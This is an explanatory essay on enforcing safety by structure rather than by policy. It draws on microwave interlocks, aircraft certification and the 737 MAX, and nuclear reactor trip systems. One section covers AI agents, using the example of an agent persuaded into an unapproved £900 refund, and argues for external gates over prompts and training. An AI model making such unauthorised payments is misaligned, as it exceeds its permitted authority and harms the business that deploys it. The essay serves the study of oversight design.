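# What AI can learn from aviation, nuclear systems, medicine and financial clearing about blocking unsafe actions

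## What does it mean to enforce a condition by structure rather than by policy?

Structural enforcement means arranging equipment, software or institutions so that an action fails when a required condition does not hold, regardless of what the person or machine attempting it intends. A policy is a written or trained rule that works only if the actor follows it. Aviation, nuclear power, the control of nuclear weapons, medicine and financial clearing (settling what banks and traders owe one another) all use both. Some writers on artificial intelligence now recommend these fields as models for AI systems that can send payments, change records or operate equipment because, they argue, these fields block dangerous acts instead of asking people not to attempt them.

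When someone opens the door of a running microwave oven, switches cut the power to the part that generates the microwaves. A sign on the wall with the words "do not open while running" is a policy with the same purpose, but a cook in a hurry can ignore it.

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Performance Standards for Microwave and Radio Frequency Emitting Products* require at least two such switches, or "safety interlocks", on every oven. At least one must be out of reach of fingers and of any straight object that can be inserted 10 centimetres. No single broken component may disable all the interlocks. A separate monitor must also check one or both of the required interlocks and, if a required interlock fails, disable the oven until someone repairs it. The same standards also rely on policy. Manufacturers must print in the manual an instruction not to run the oven with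 the door open and a warning not to defeat or tamper with the interlocks. An owner with tools can presumably still bypass the switches, and the standards rely mainly on the printed warning to prevent that.

The switches can also fail without anyone trying to defeat them. *Incident of Open Door Microwave Oven Operation Caused by a Loose Connector*, a letter to manufacturers from Robert Britain, a compliance director at the US Bureau of Radiological Health, described an oven in which a loose connector touched the neighbouring terminal, welded to it and fed power round every interlock. The manufacturer examined more than 2,500 unsold ovens, and the Bureau concluded that the case was isolated. Another of Britain's letters reported three ovens that ran with the door open because someone had wired them wrongly. In a later case, a laboratory worker used a household oven to heat corrosive chemicals,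 and the vapours ruined both interlock switches and the monitor. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several supposedly independent safeguards together. A designer's claim that an action is impossible therefore holds only while the structure is intact and people use it for its intended purpose.

### The basic terms

Safety engineers have never settled on one vocabulary. Sklet's *Safety barriers* (2006), a literature survey motivated mainly by the Norwegian offshore industry's need for clearer terms, found no common definition even of "safety barrier". The definitions below are therefore working ones, close to ordinary usage in most of these fields.

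A *consequential action* changes something outside the system and is hard or impossible to undo, such as injecting a drug or wiring money abroad. A *precondition* is something that must be true before an action may go ahead, such as the oven door being shut. A *gate* is a check by something other than the actor that allows or refuses an action at the moment it is attempted. A cash machine that confirms with the bank that the account holds enough money is a gate. An *interlock* is a physical or logical link that makes one operation impossible while another condition holds. According to the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, whose scheme Sklet reports, interlocks are meant to keep events in the right order or keep two events apart in time.

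A *certificate* is permission that an authority grants in advance to a design, product, person or organisation after examining evidence. *Containment* is a barrier that limits the harm after something inside it has failed, as a firewall does when a room is burning. An *override* is a permitted way past a gate, usually for emergencies, such as the glass panel that releases a locked exit door. A *workaround* is an unpermitted way past a gate that users adopt to get work done, such as wedging that door open because they are tired of fetching the key.

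A *fail-safe* device is designed so that a failure leaves the system in its least harmful state. The oven monitor is fail-safe because its failure turns the oven off, which harms nobody. Designers have to know which state is least harmful, because it is not always "off". An aircraft engine that shut itself down in flight at the first doubtful sensor reading would be dangerous.

An older classification of barriers also reflects the difference between structure and policy. Hollnagel's *Risk plus barriers = safety?* sorts barriers into physical, functional, symbolic and incorporeal. As Sklet explains the scheme, a physical barrier, such as a wall or a railing, blocks movement. A functional barrier sets a precondition that the user or the system must meet before going further, and interlocks are the standard example. A symbolic barrier, such as a sign or a signal, needs somebody to interpret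 it and can be disregarded. An incorporeal barrier is a rule or guideline that is not present in the situation, so the user has to know and remember it. The first two types enforce a condition by structure and the last two by policy. Hollnagel argues that barriers are necessary but basically reactive, and that they cannot guarantee safety by themselves.

### Four forms of enforcement

People who praise "hard constraints" often run together arrangements that work quite differently. One question separates them: what happens if the actor proceeds anyway?

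| Form | If the actor proceeds anyway | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission granted in advance | The act succeeds, and a penalty may follow | A driving licence |
| A check at the moment of action | The check refuses the request and nothing changes | A cash machine that refuses to pay out |
| Physical incapacity | The attempt has no effect, because the means are missing or disconnected | An oven with its door open |
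| Limits on harm afterwards | The act succeeds, and a barrier confines the damage | A firewall or a sprinkler system |

The distinction between structure and policy follows the legal scholar Lessig's (1999) reasoning in *The Law of the Horse*. Law and social norms mostly work by punishing people after they act, whereas what he calls architecture constrains them as they act. Architecture here means the physical world, both natural and built, and by extension software. A brick wall physically stops people from walking through it, and a password prompt similarly blocks users without the password from a computer network.

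By this test, a certificate on its own is the weakest of the four. A car starts whether or not the driver has a licence. Certificates become more effective when someone adds a gate where they are checked and anyone without one is stopped, as when airline staff refuse to board a passenger who has no passport. Much of the argument about whether a given field "structurally" prevents unsafe acts is about whether such a gate exists and whether it covers every route to the act.

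Gates and physical incapacity can be hard to tell apart, especially in software, where an interlock may be a few lines of code. A gate checks each request and can wrongly allow or refuse it, while incapacity, such as cutting an oven's power, prevents the action without checking anything. Incapacity also blocks the rare action that is justified, so designers who expect emergencies tend to prefer a gate with an override.

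Containment belongs in the table because engineers count it as a safeguard, although it prevents no action. Sklet notes that industrial standards commonly divide barriers into prevention, control and mitigation. His example is a leak of flammable material from process equipment. Inspections and leak tests aim to prevent the release, an automatic shutdown reduces its size, and water sprays and escape routes limit the harm a fire can do to people. A plant needs the later barriers because its designers expect the earlier ones to fail sometimes.

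Whether a condition is enforced by structure or by policy also depends on whose actions are being constrained. The oven's interlock is a structural constraint on the cook, but the federal requirement to fit one is a legal constraint on the manufacturer, which could in principle build an oven without it and face the consequences later. Lessig calls this indirect regulation, where the law changes the architecture and that constrains everyone else. Most structural safeguards also depend on an institution whose members have to follow a policy of installing, testing and repairing them.

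### AI agents, tool calls and instructions

A large language model, the kind of AI behind current chatbots, takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot move money or delete a file. An *AI agent* is such a model connected to tools that let it act. To use a tool, the model produces a *tool call*, a piece of structured text that names the tool and gives the details, such as a request to refund £900 to a certain customer. Ordinary software outside the model reads the request, carries it out and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce its next step. Because the model can act only through this outside software, a gate can be placed there.

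Developers also try to govern agents by influencing the model itself, mainly through system prompts and training. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the operator places before everything else the model reads. *Training* adjusts the model's internal numbers to make some outputs more likely and others less. Suppose a shop wants no refund above £200 without a manager's approval. It can write that rule into the system prompt or use a model trained to respect such rules. Either measure may make improper requests rare. But if the model still requests an unapproved £900 refund, because it misread the case or a customer persuaded it, the payment software pays the money out.

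The shop can instead program the payment software to reject any larger refund unless the manager's approval appears in a record that the agent cannot edit. The same mistaken request then produces an error message instead of a refund. In the terms set out above, the prompt and the training are policy, and the check is a gate. The shop could also give the agent no refund tool, which is incapacity, or let it draw only on an account holding £1,000, which is containment. A certificate would be some authority's approval of the model, or of the whole agent, before the shop used it.

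The gate is not necessarily more reliable than a prompt or training. A well-trained model might break its rule less often than a badly written check lets a bad payment through, and a check can test only what its programmers managed to specify. But prompts and training protect the shop only through the model's output, which is the thing in doubt, while a working gate protects it even when that output is wrong.

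### Ciappa's argument for governing the authority to act

In January 2026, Chris Ciappa turned this distinction into a general thesis about AI in *Execution Authority as the Missing Control Surface in AI Governance*. He argues that legal and operational risk begins when an institution lets a system read, change, deny, escalate or execute something in the outside world. He calls that permission "execution authority" and holds that it is the boundary to govern. This includes systems that only read outside data as well as those that take consequential actions. Debate about AI governance, he says, concentrates instead on how models behave, such as whether they are biased, whether anyone can explain their outputs, and whether they are "aligned" with what people want.

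He argues that most current safeguards come too late. Audit logs, review queues and explanations after the fact help to assign blame, but the system has already acted. System prompts, policy texts and training come earlier, but he dismisses them as "behavioral nudges". He instead wants "architectural admissibility", a test before every execution of whether this system may act in this domain, under these conditions, at this moment. The test does not depend on how confident the model is or how good its answer looks. In his example, a letter refusing someone a benefit may be considerate and well reasoned, but it still violates due process if nobody with authority approved sending it.

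Ciappa calls the preconditions in such a test invariants. They must apply before the act and require no judgement at the moment of action. His examples include whether the law has delegated authority to the system, whether a required human authorisation has taken place and whether due process has been satisfied. A computer can easily look up a recorded authorisation. Due process is harder to check because lawyers argue about what it requires, and Ciappa does not explain how a check could settle it without the interpretation he rules out.

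He presents AI as the exception among dangerous technologies. He writes that no framework of "ethical aviation" substitutes for airworthiness certification, and no "responsible nuclear operator" policy replaces physical containment. He makes a similar case for medicine, where hospitals control who may perform which procedures and who can access restricted drugs. But airworthiness certification grants permission in advance, and physical containment limits harm only after a failure, which he elsewhere regards as too late, so neither checks an action at the moment it is taken.

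The main reason to check the comparisons before building on them is that Ciappa asserts what the other fields do without examining any of them. He gives no rate at which their safeguards fail and does not discuss overrides or workarounds. He also has a commercial interest, though that does not make his argument wrong. He is a consultant and the founder of Samirac Partners, and the article ends by offering a 30-minute "diagnostic" for $250 that is supposed to determine whether a client can safely delegate authority to an AI system. He had submitted the piece to several law and technology journals and published it himself rather than wait for their reviews.

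His references do not fill the gap. For nuclear operations and financial clearing, he cites a congressional report on nuclear command and control, but the report number he gives belongs to *U.S. Role in the World* (2019), a general Congressional Research Service paper on American foreign policy. He also cites a report on how agencies delegate authority, but its number belongs to the same service's *Chevron Deference* (2023), a primer on how courts treat agencies' interpretations of the law.

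Three of his statements are nevertheless definite enough to test against the record:

- **Aviation.** Commercial aviation does not rely on the pilot's judgement or good faith to determine whether an aircraft may take off, and a pilot cannot decide to exceed the aircraft's structural limits. The test is whether anything other than the crew's own restraint stops a captain who sets off in an aircraft that fails the conditions.
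- **Nuclear command.** The designers of nuclear command-and-control systems have made unauthorised launch "structurally impossible, not merely unlikely". Here one has to ask whether an attempt by people who have physical access to a weapon, but no authority to use it, would fail, and whether it would fail for every type of weapon.
- **Financial clearing.** Clearing systems impose hard settlement constraints, which keep one firm's default from setting off others. If a bank submits a payment that it cannot cover, the system may reject the payment, or it may let the payment through and leave other members to absorb the loss.

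## What must be true before an aircraft may fly, and what stops it otherwise?

Before an airliner may carry passengers, a regulator has to approve its design, the factory that builds it and the individual aircraft. On the day of the flight, a captain has to accept the aircraft. The American version of this system, which this section follows from design to takeoff, depends on the pilot's judgement and good faith, although Ciappa holds that the system depends on neither.

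### From design to departure

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, grants a *type certificate* for a design once the manufacturer has shown, by analysis, ground tests and test flights, that it meets the airworthiness standards for that class of aircraft. For the factory's *production approval*, the FAA then examines the manufacturer's quality system, because each aircraft built must match the approved design. Each finished aircraft gets its own *airworthiness certificate* when the FAA, or someone acting for it, finds that the aircraft matches that design and is in a condition for safe operation.

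That certificate is a sheet of paper, and the engines start without it. *§ 91.203 Civil aircraft*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), forbids anyone to operate a civil aircraft unless a current airworthiness certificate and a registration are on board. The airworthiness certificate must be displayed at the cabin or cockpit entrance, where passengers or crew can read it.

Approval can also change after delivery. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an *airworthiness directive*, a binding order to inspect, repair or alter something, often by a deadline. The airline's mechanics do the work and sign for it, and inspectors can audit the records. It is illegal to fly an aircraft with an overdue directive, but nothing physically stops the aircraft from taking off.

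Something is nearly always broken on a large aircraft, so airlines also work from a *minimum equipment list*, which the FAA approves for each operator. It sets out which items may be out of action at departure and under what conditions. For instance, an aircraft with a faulty anti-icing valve might be allowed to leave only on a route without icing. The list in effect overrides the general requirement that everything work, and mechanics and pilots apply it by reading it.

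The pilot in command makes the final decision on whether an aircraft is safe to fly. Under the eCFR's *§ 91.7 Civil aircraft airworthiness*, nobody may operate a civil aircraft that is not airworthy, and the pilot in command "is responsible for determining whether that aircraft is in condition for safe flight". The pilot must also discontinue the flight if unairworthy mechanical, electrical or structural conditions occur. Ciappa is therefore wrong about the rule that applies at departure, because it relies on the pilot's judgement, which he thinks aviation does without.

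A weaker version of his claim still holds. A captain can refuse an aircraft whose papers are in order, but cannot make an uncertified aircraft legal by judging it fit. On scheduled US airline flights, a dispatcher, who is a licensed employee on the ground, must also authorise the departure, and mechanics must sign the aircraft off after maintenance. These checks presumably stop most unfit aircraft from leaving, but they depend on someone withholding a signature and the captain respecting the refusal. A horn sounds if the crew begins the take-off run with the flaps wrongly set, but the pilots can still carry on. A captain who sets off regardless may lose their licence afterwards. The system therefore falls mostly in the category of permission granted in advance, with some human checks around it.

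### How rare a failure has to be

Much of the protection comes earlier, from what the manufacturer has to prove to get the type certificate. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) describes one acceptable way to satisfy the federal rule on aircraft systems, though manufacturers may propose another. Engineers list the *failure conditions*, which are the effects that failures or errors could have on the aircraft and the people in or near it. They grade each condition by severity, and more severe conditions must be less likely to occur.

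| Severity | Effect | Highest average rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million flight hours |
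| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

These figures are orders of magnitude, and at the two rarest levels the FAA will accept a result within a factor of three. The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each catastrophic condition separately, so it is not the permitted rate of crashes. In words, the FAA wants each such condition to be so unlikely that nobody expects it to occur in the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet accumulates 300 million hours, and a condition at exactly the permitted rate would occur 0.3 times on average. Scholars dispute whether anyone can calculate such rates in advance, though Downer (2016) accepts that the evidence from aviation suggests it is possible in that field.

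A low probability of catastrophe is not enough by itself, because no single failure is allowed to cause one. Designers have to assume that any one component or connection will fail during any one flight, and then show that the aircraft survives. The FAA makes a narrow exception for failures that any experienced person would dismiss as unrealistic, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for it.

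To see how the two requirements work together, suppose a control system has two channels. Either can do the job alone, but losing both is catastrophic. Each channel fails on average once in 100,000 flight hours, a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the failures are independent, and the crew confirms before every one-hour flight that both channels work, the chance of losing both in that hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the 10⁻⁹ target.

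If the second channel is instead a standby whose failure nobody notices, and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed just before a test is about 1,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻². A failure of the working channel would then be fatal, so the risk in that hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the target. (The average over the interval is about half that.) Testing every 10 hours limits the chance of a hidden failure to 10⁻⁴ and brings the risk back to 10⁻⁹, which is also the balance that the circular gives for a component of this reliability. The FAA calls such hidden faults *latent failures* and wants designers to eliminate them where practical, for instance with monitors that reveal a fault at once, before relying on periodic checks.

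The multiplication also assumes that nothing disables both channels together. Suppose one channel failure in 1,000 comes from a power supply that the two share. Failures of that supply alone would disable both channels at a rate of 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the target. The design would fail certification even without this calculation, because the FAA counts any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure. Its examples of common causes include leaking fluids, local fires, mistakes in design or maintenance, and the failure of a sensor that feeds several systems.

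Safety calculations largely leave out human error because the FAA considers it infeasible to put a probability on mistakes by crews or mechanics. Analysts may assume that pilots will respond successfully to a warning if they can recognise it and the response does not overload them. This assumption matters a great deal in the case of the 737 MAX.

The one-in-a-billion figure also excludes deliberate attacks, so it should not be quoted as a measure of resistance to them. The circular covers external events such as gusts, lightning, bird strikes and cabin fires, but its definition excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". Someone who understands a system can disable both channels together, and multiplying two small failure probabilities doesn't show how often that will happen. The industry has separate security standards for such threats.

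### Software levels and traceability

Software fails because someone specified or wrote it incorrectly, not because it wears out, and a complex system can be in too many states for engineers to test them all. For such systems, the FAA accepts *development assurance*, which is evidence that the developers have systematically looked for and corrected errors. The FAA expects more rigour when a malfunction could do more harm.

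The recognised standard for software is DO-178C, published by the industry body RTCA. It has five levels that follow the severity classes. Level A is for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophic condition, and Levels B, C and D correspond to hazardous, major and minor conditions. Level E is for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. Higher levels require more activities, more of them carried out by someone other than the developer, and more thorough tests. At Level C, the tests must exercise every statement. At Level B, they must also take every decision both ways. At Level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

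Developers also have to maintain *traceability*, a set of links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Take a requirement that the thrust reversers stay locked in flight. A reviewer can follow it down to the lines of code that hold the lock and to the tests that try to defeat it. The links also run backwards, so the reviewer can pick a line of code and ask which requirement it serves. Code that serves none is suspect, because nobody asked for it and perhaps nobody has thought about what it does. (Machine-learned components break this chain, since nobody can match the numbers inside a neural network to written requirements.)

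The method seems to work well for checking that a system meets its requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They describe the techniques as slow and expensive but quite elementary, mainly code reviews, automated code analysis and testing. They trace all modern aircraft failures to requirements that did not deal with the hazards. This is a sweeping judgement by two specialists, not a count of accidents, but it fits what traceability can do. A complete chain of links proves that the program does what the requirement specifies, but not that the requirement is right.

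According to the same paper, the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, never software on its own. A program can be dangerous only in a particular aircraft doing a particular thing, so its hazards can't be assessed without considering both.

### What the aircraft will not let a pilot do

Some aircraft do restrict their pilots once in the air. On a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, computers translate the pilot's control inputs into movements of the surfaces on the wings and tail. Airbus programs those computers, in normal operation, to keep the aircraft within set limits of bank, pitch and load. A pilot who holds the stick fully back gets the hardest pull-up the limits allow. On Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, such as the 777, the controls grow heavier near the limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed it. Engineers call both arrangements *flight-envelope protection*.

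The disagreement is about who should have final control in a situation nobody planned for. With hard limits, a frightened pilot can pull as hard as possible without stalling the aircraft or overstressing the wings. The argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and a crew about to hit a mountain might reasonably accept damage to the wings to avoid it.

Ciappa also says that a pilot cannot decide to exceed the aircraft's structural limits. This is roughly true of an Airbus when everything is working, but certain sensor or computer failures remove the hard limits on the pilot's inputs. It is not true of the 777, or of older designs such as the 737, which has no comparable set of hard limits.

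Simpler interlocks also guard particular controls. An airliner slows down after landing with its wheel brakes, with spoilers (panels that rise from the wings and reduce their lift) and with thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Reversers and fully extended spoilers are dangerous in the air. Before 1991 the industry thought that crews could usually control an aircraft if a reverser opened in flight, because many had done so. The crash of a Lauda Air 767 that year showed that this belief was largely wrong, according to the FAA's *Boeing 767-300ER*. This is a good reason to lock the reversers until the aircraft is on the ground, provided that the lock can detect when it has landed.

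On 14 September 1993, this kind of lock held for nine seconds too long as Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a tailwind. According to the official accident report (transcribed online by the University of Bielefeld, 1996), the spoilers would extend only if both main landing-gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers would deploy only if both legs were compressed.

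The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and came in about 20 knots fast. They were also banking to counter a crosswind, so the right-hand wheels touched down first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The pilots believed they had landed and selected full reverse thrust, but nothing happened. The systems did not release the spoilers and reversers until the left-hand wheels came down, nine seconds and 755 metres later. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition, began to work about four seconds after that, on a runway covered in water. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and struck an embankment. One of the pilots and one passenger died.

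The interlock had not malfunctioned. Its designers used weight and wheel speed to determine whether the aircraft was on the ground. For nine seconds, those measurements kept the lock on while the crew needed to stop, and the crew could not override it, even in an emergency.

The investigators nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause. The tailwind was well over the aircraft's 10-knot limit, the touchdown was late and fast, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. The design of the braking systems and limited guidance on landing distances contributed. An override might have helped the aircraft stop in less distance, but it would also have let a confused crew open the reversers in flight.

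### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX passed every stage of approval, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other. The longest account here is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Investigators collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records for it. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

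The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than its predecessor's and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time.

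On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a refurbished sensor that a mechanic had just installed. The sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat worked out what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser, which overrode MCAS. But the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day another crew flew the same aircraft as flight 610, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

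The fail-safe principle, that no single failure may be catastrophic, was already in the 1988 guidance in force when the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. The principle still allowed the MAX to rely on one sensor because the severity class of a false activation depended on how quickly pilots were expected to respond. Federal guidelines assumed that they would respond to an unwanted movement of this kind within four seconds. If they do, the crew can manage the problem, the condition is not catastrophic, and a single sensor is allowable. If they take much longer, the same fault can destroy the aircraft, so the design needs to survive a bad sensor without their help. In Boeing's simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault, and found the result "catastrophic".

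Boeing did not pass that result to the FAA or to airlines, and no rule required it to. It also did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, which would have brought closer scrutiny, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing left most pilots unaware of the system, even though its safety depended on their reacting quickly. An alert meant to tell crews when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft after learning this.

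The FAA had not examined all of this itself. It authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf, because a modern airliner involves more engineering detail than a regulator could easily staff. In 2013 one such employee at Boeing agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid extra certification requirements and pilot training. In 2016 one such employee raised concerns inside the company about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but those concerns did not reach the FAA and led to no adequate change. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry. The committee concluded that the arrangement has built-in conflicts of interest. That is hard to dispute on these facts, but it does not follow that FAA engineers would have caught the error if they had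 done all the work.

Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took two crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the regulations were flawed. The certification had relied on a wrong assumption about how quickly a pilot reacts when the nose drops. Every later permission takes the type certificate as given, so that assumption is not tested again. Factory inspectors confirm that each aircraft matches the approved design, the airworthiness certificate records that it does, and the captain checks that the certificate is on display. The mistake was therefore built into every aircraft, and better factory inspection would only have made each one match the flawed design more closely.

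At first, the remedies were mostly policy. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that added instructions for crews to the flight manual. After the Ethiopian crash, China, the European Union, Canada and others grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March 2019. The grounding was also a legal order, and it worked because airlines obeyed it. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, on condition that operators install new software that compares the readings of both sensors.

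Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act at the end of that year. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and it gives the agency more control over which company employees may act on its behalf. The Act also called for clearer documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them, which the FAA cites as one reason for its 2024 circular. Manufacturers who follow the circular now have to verify that crews will notice a failure and can reasonably deal with it in time. They should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and in complex cases they may need to test crew responses in a simulator or in flight. The probability that a crew will respond incorrectly is still not quantified.

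## How does a nuclear reactor shut itself down and contain a failure?

When certain measurements in a nuclear reactor cross a set limit, equipment stops the reactor within seconds, even if the operators disagree or haven't noticed. An airliner has no comparable system at departure, when the captain decides whether to go. Stopping a reactor does not immediately make it safe, however.

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, some of which split more atoms, and this chain reaction continues until something absorbs enough of the neutrons. Control rods absorb neutrons, and inserting all of them stops the reaction. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off *decay heat*, which is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power just after shutdown and about half a per cent a day later. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat,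 that means roughly 200 megawatts at first and 15 the next day, which is enough to melt the fuel unless cooling continues after shutdown.

### Barriers around the fuel

*Defence in depth* means placing several safeguards one behind another, so that the public is harmed only if all of them fail. In a typical water-cooled reactor, the ceramic fuel pellets hold most of the radioactive material that forms inside them. Sealed metal tubes, called *cladding*, enclose the pellets. A thick steel vessel and its pipes hold the cooling water that surrounds the tubes. The containment building, usually made of reinforced concrete with a steel lining, encloses all of this.

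The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors, and the General Design Criteria in the eCFR set its minimum requirements for water-cooled plants. The reactor vessel and cooling pipes must have an "extremely low probability" of leaking abnormally or rupturing. The containment's designers may not rely on this, and must assume that the largest pipe in the cooling system has broken, with water escaping from both ends. The containment building has to withstand the resulting pressure and heat, with a margin, and leak no more than its design allows.

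Containment designers may still assume that emergency cooling partly works. The design margin has to allow for the energy of chemical reactions that follow "degradation but not total failure" of that cooling. If cooling fails completely, the cladding overheats and reacts with steam, which releases more heat and produces hydrogen, an explosive gas. Molten fuel can then damage the reactor vessel, and the pressure in the containment rises. A single loss of cooling can therefore defeat all the barriers in turn, so they are not fully independent. An NRC advisory committee later recommended that the criteria for future plants specify the challenges a severe accident poses to containment.

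Another criterion relies on physics rather than equipment, so no operator can switch the protection off. Designers must choose a core in which a rapid rise in the chain reaction tends to weaken the reaction, for instance because hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons.

### From the sensor to the falling rods

Engineers call an automatic shutdown a *trip* or a *scram*. Suppose that a fault starts to withdraw control rods from a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, and the power climbs. The shutdown then goes through these steps:

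1. **Sensors.** Four detectors outside the core measure the neutrons, which indicate the power. Each belongs to its own *channel*, with separate wiring and a separate power supply. Other sets of sensors measure pressure, temperature and the flow of cooling water.
2. **Trip limits.** Each channel compares its reading with a limit, which for high power is often about 109 per cent of full power. Engineers set the limit below the level at which damage could begin, to allow for instrument errors and for the time a shutdown takes.
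3. **Voting.** A logic circuit counts the channels that are over the limit. If at least two of the four are, it orders a shutdown.
4. **Rod insertion.** Circuit breakers open and cut the current to the magnetic latches that hold up the rods. The rods drop into the core under their own weight in two or three seconds. (In a boiling water reactor the rods enter from below, and stored high-pressure water drives them up.)
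5. **Cooling.** Other signals stop the turbine and, where necessary, start pumps to remove the decay heat.

Electricity holds the control rods up, so a power cut drops them and shuts the reactor down. Designers do this to meet the criterion that the protection system must fail into a safe state, or one they have shown to be acceptable, if it loses power, is disconnected or is exposed to conditions such as fire, steam or water. As with aircraft, no single failure may disable the system, and failures with a common cause count as one.

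The criteria also require designers to separate the protection system from the control system, which adjusts the reactor during normal operation, for example by moving rods to hold the power steady. If both systems used the same detector and it stuck at a low reading, the control system would withdraw rods to raise the power and the protection system would fail to detect the rise. The two systems may share some parts, but if a shared part fails, what remains must still meet every requirement for reliability, redundancy and independence.

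A trip system lets operators act, then interrupts them if the measured result crosses a limit. It is not quite a gate, because operators don't submit requests for it to approve. It responds the same way to a mistake, a broken valve or sabotage, provided the sensors detect the effect and the equipment still works. Many plants also have true interlocks, such as one that blocks further rod withdrawal when power gets too high.

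### Why two channels out of four?

A protection system can fail to stop the reactor when it should, or stop it for no reason. Suppose that each channel misses a real emergency with probability 0.01, independently of the others. A two-out-of-four system fails only if three or four channels miss it together. There are four ways to choose the three that fail, so the probability is

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004,

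or about 4 failures in a million demands.

Now suppose that each channel also has a 0.01 chance of tripping falsely at a given moment. A false shutdown needs at least two of them to do so together, and there are six possible pairs. The probability is

6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006,

or about 6 in 10,000. Other voting rules give different results with the same channels:

| Votes needed for a shutdown | Missed shutdowns per million | False shutdowns per million |
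|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.01 | 39,400 |
| 2 of 4 | 4 | 592 |
| 3 of 4 | 592 | 4 |
| 4 of 4 | 39,400 | 0.01 |
| 2 of 3 | 298 | 298 |

With a fixed number of channels, requiring fewer votes for a shutdown makes missed shutdowns rarer and false ones more common. A two-out-of-four rule favors shutting down, since a missed shutdown can destroy the reactor and a false one mostly costs money. Designers don't lower the requirement to one vote, partly because of the lost electricity and partly because every sudden shutdown stresses the plant and makes it depend on its cooling systems.

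The fourth channel also helps with maintenance. The criteria require that technicians be able to test channels while the reactor runs, and that taking one out of service not normally remove the minimum redundancy. When technicians bypass one of four channels, the system needs only two of the remaining three to work, so it can still tolerate a failure. With only three channels to begin with, bypassing one means both of the others have to work, and a single fault would prevent a shutdown.

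All these figures assume that the channels fail independently. A shared error, such as a technician miscalibrating all four, would make that assumption false. The criteria date from 1971, and their introduction still lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures" of redundant parts among the matters not yet suitably defined.

### Limits that people have to obey

Trips respond only to what the sensors measure. A reactor can run at normal power and pressure while its emergency pumps are broken, and this would not set off a trip on power or pressure. Such cases are covered by *technical specifications*, a set of operating limits attached to the plant's operating licence. The NRC explains that these limits keep the plant within the boundaries of its safety analysis.

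They include *limiting conditions for operation*, which set the minimum that safety equipment must be able to do. If the plant does not meet one, the operating company must shut the reactor down or follow a permitted remedy until it does. The NRC explained in a letter to reactor owners that most of these conditions require every redundant part of a safety system to be in working order, so that the system can still do its job if one part fails. If one of two emergency diesel generators breaks down, for example, the other can still run the plant's pumps in a power cut, but the plant would have no emergency generator if that one failed too. A common rule gives the operators 72 hours to repair the broken generator before they must begin a shutdown.

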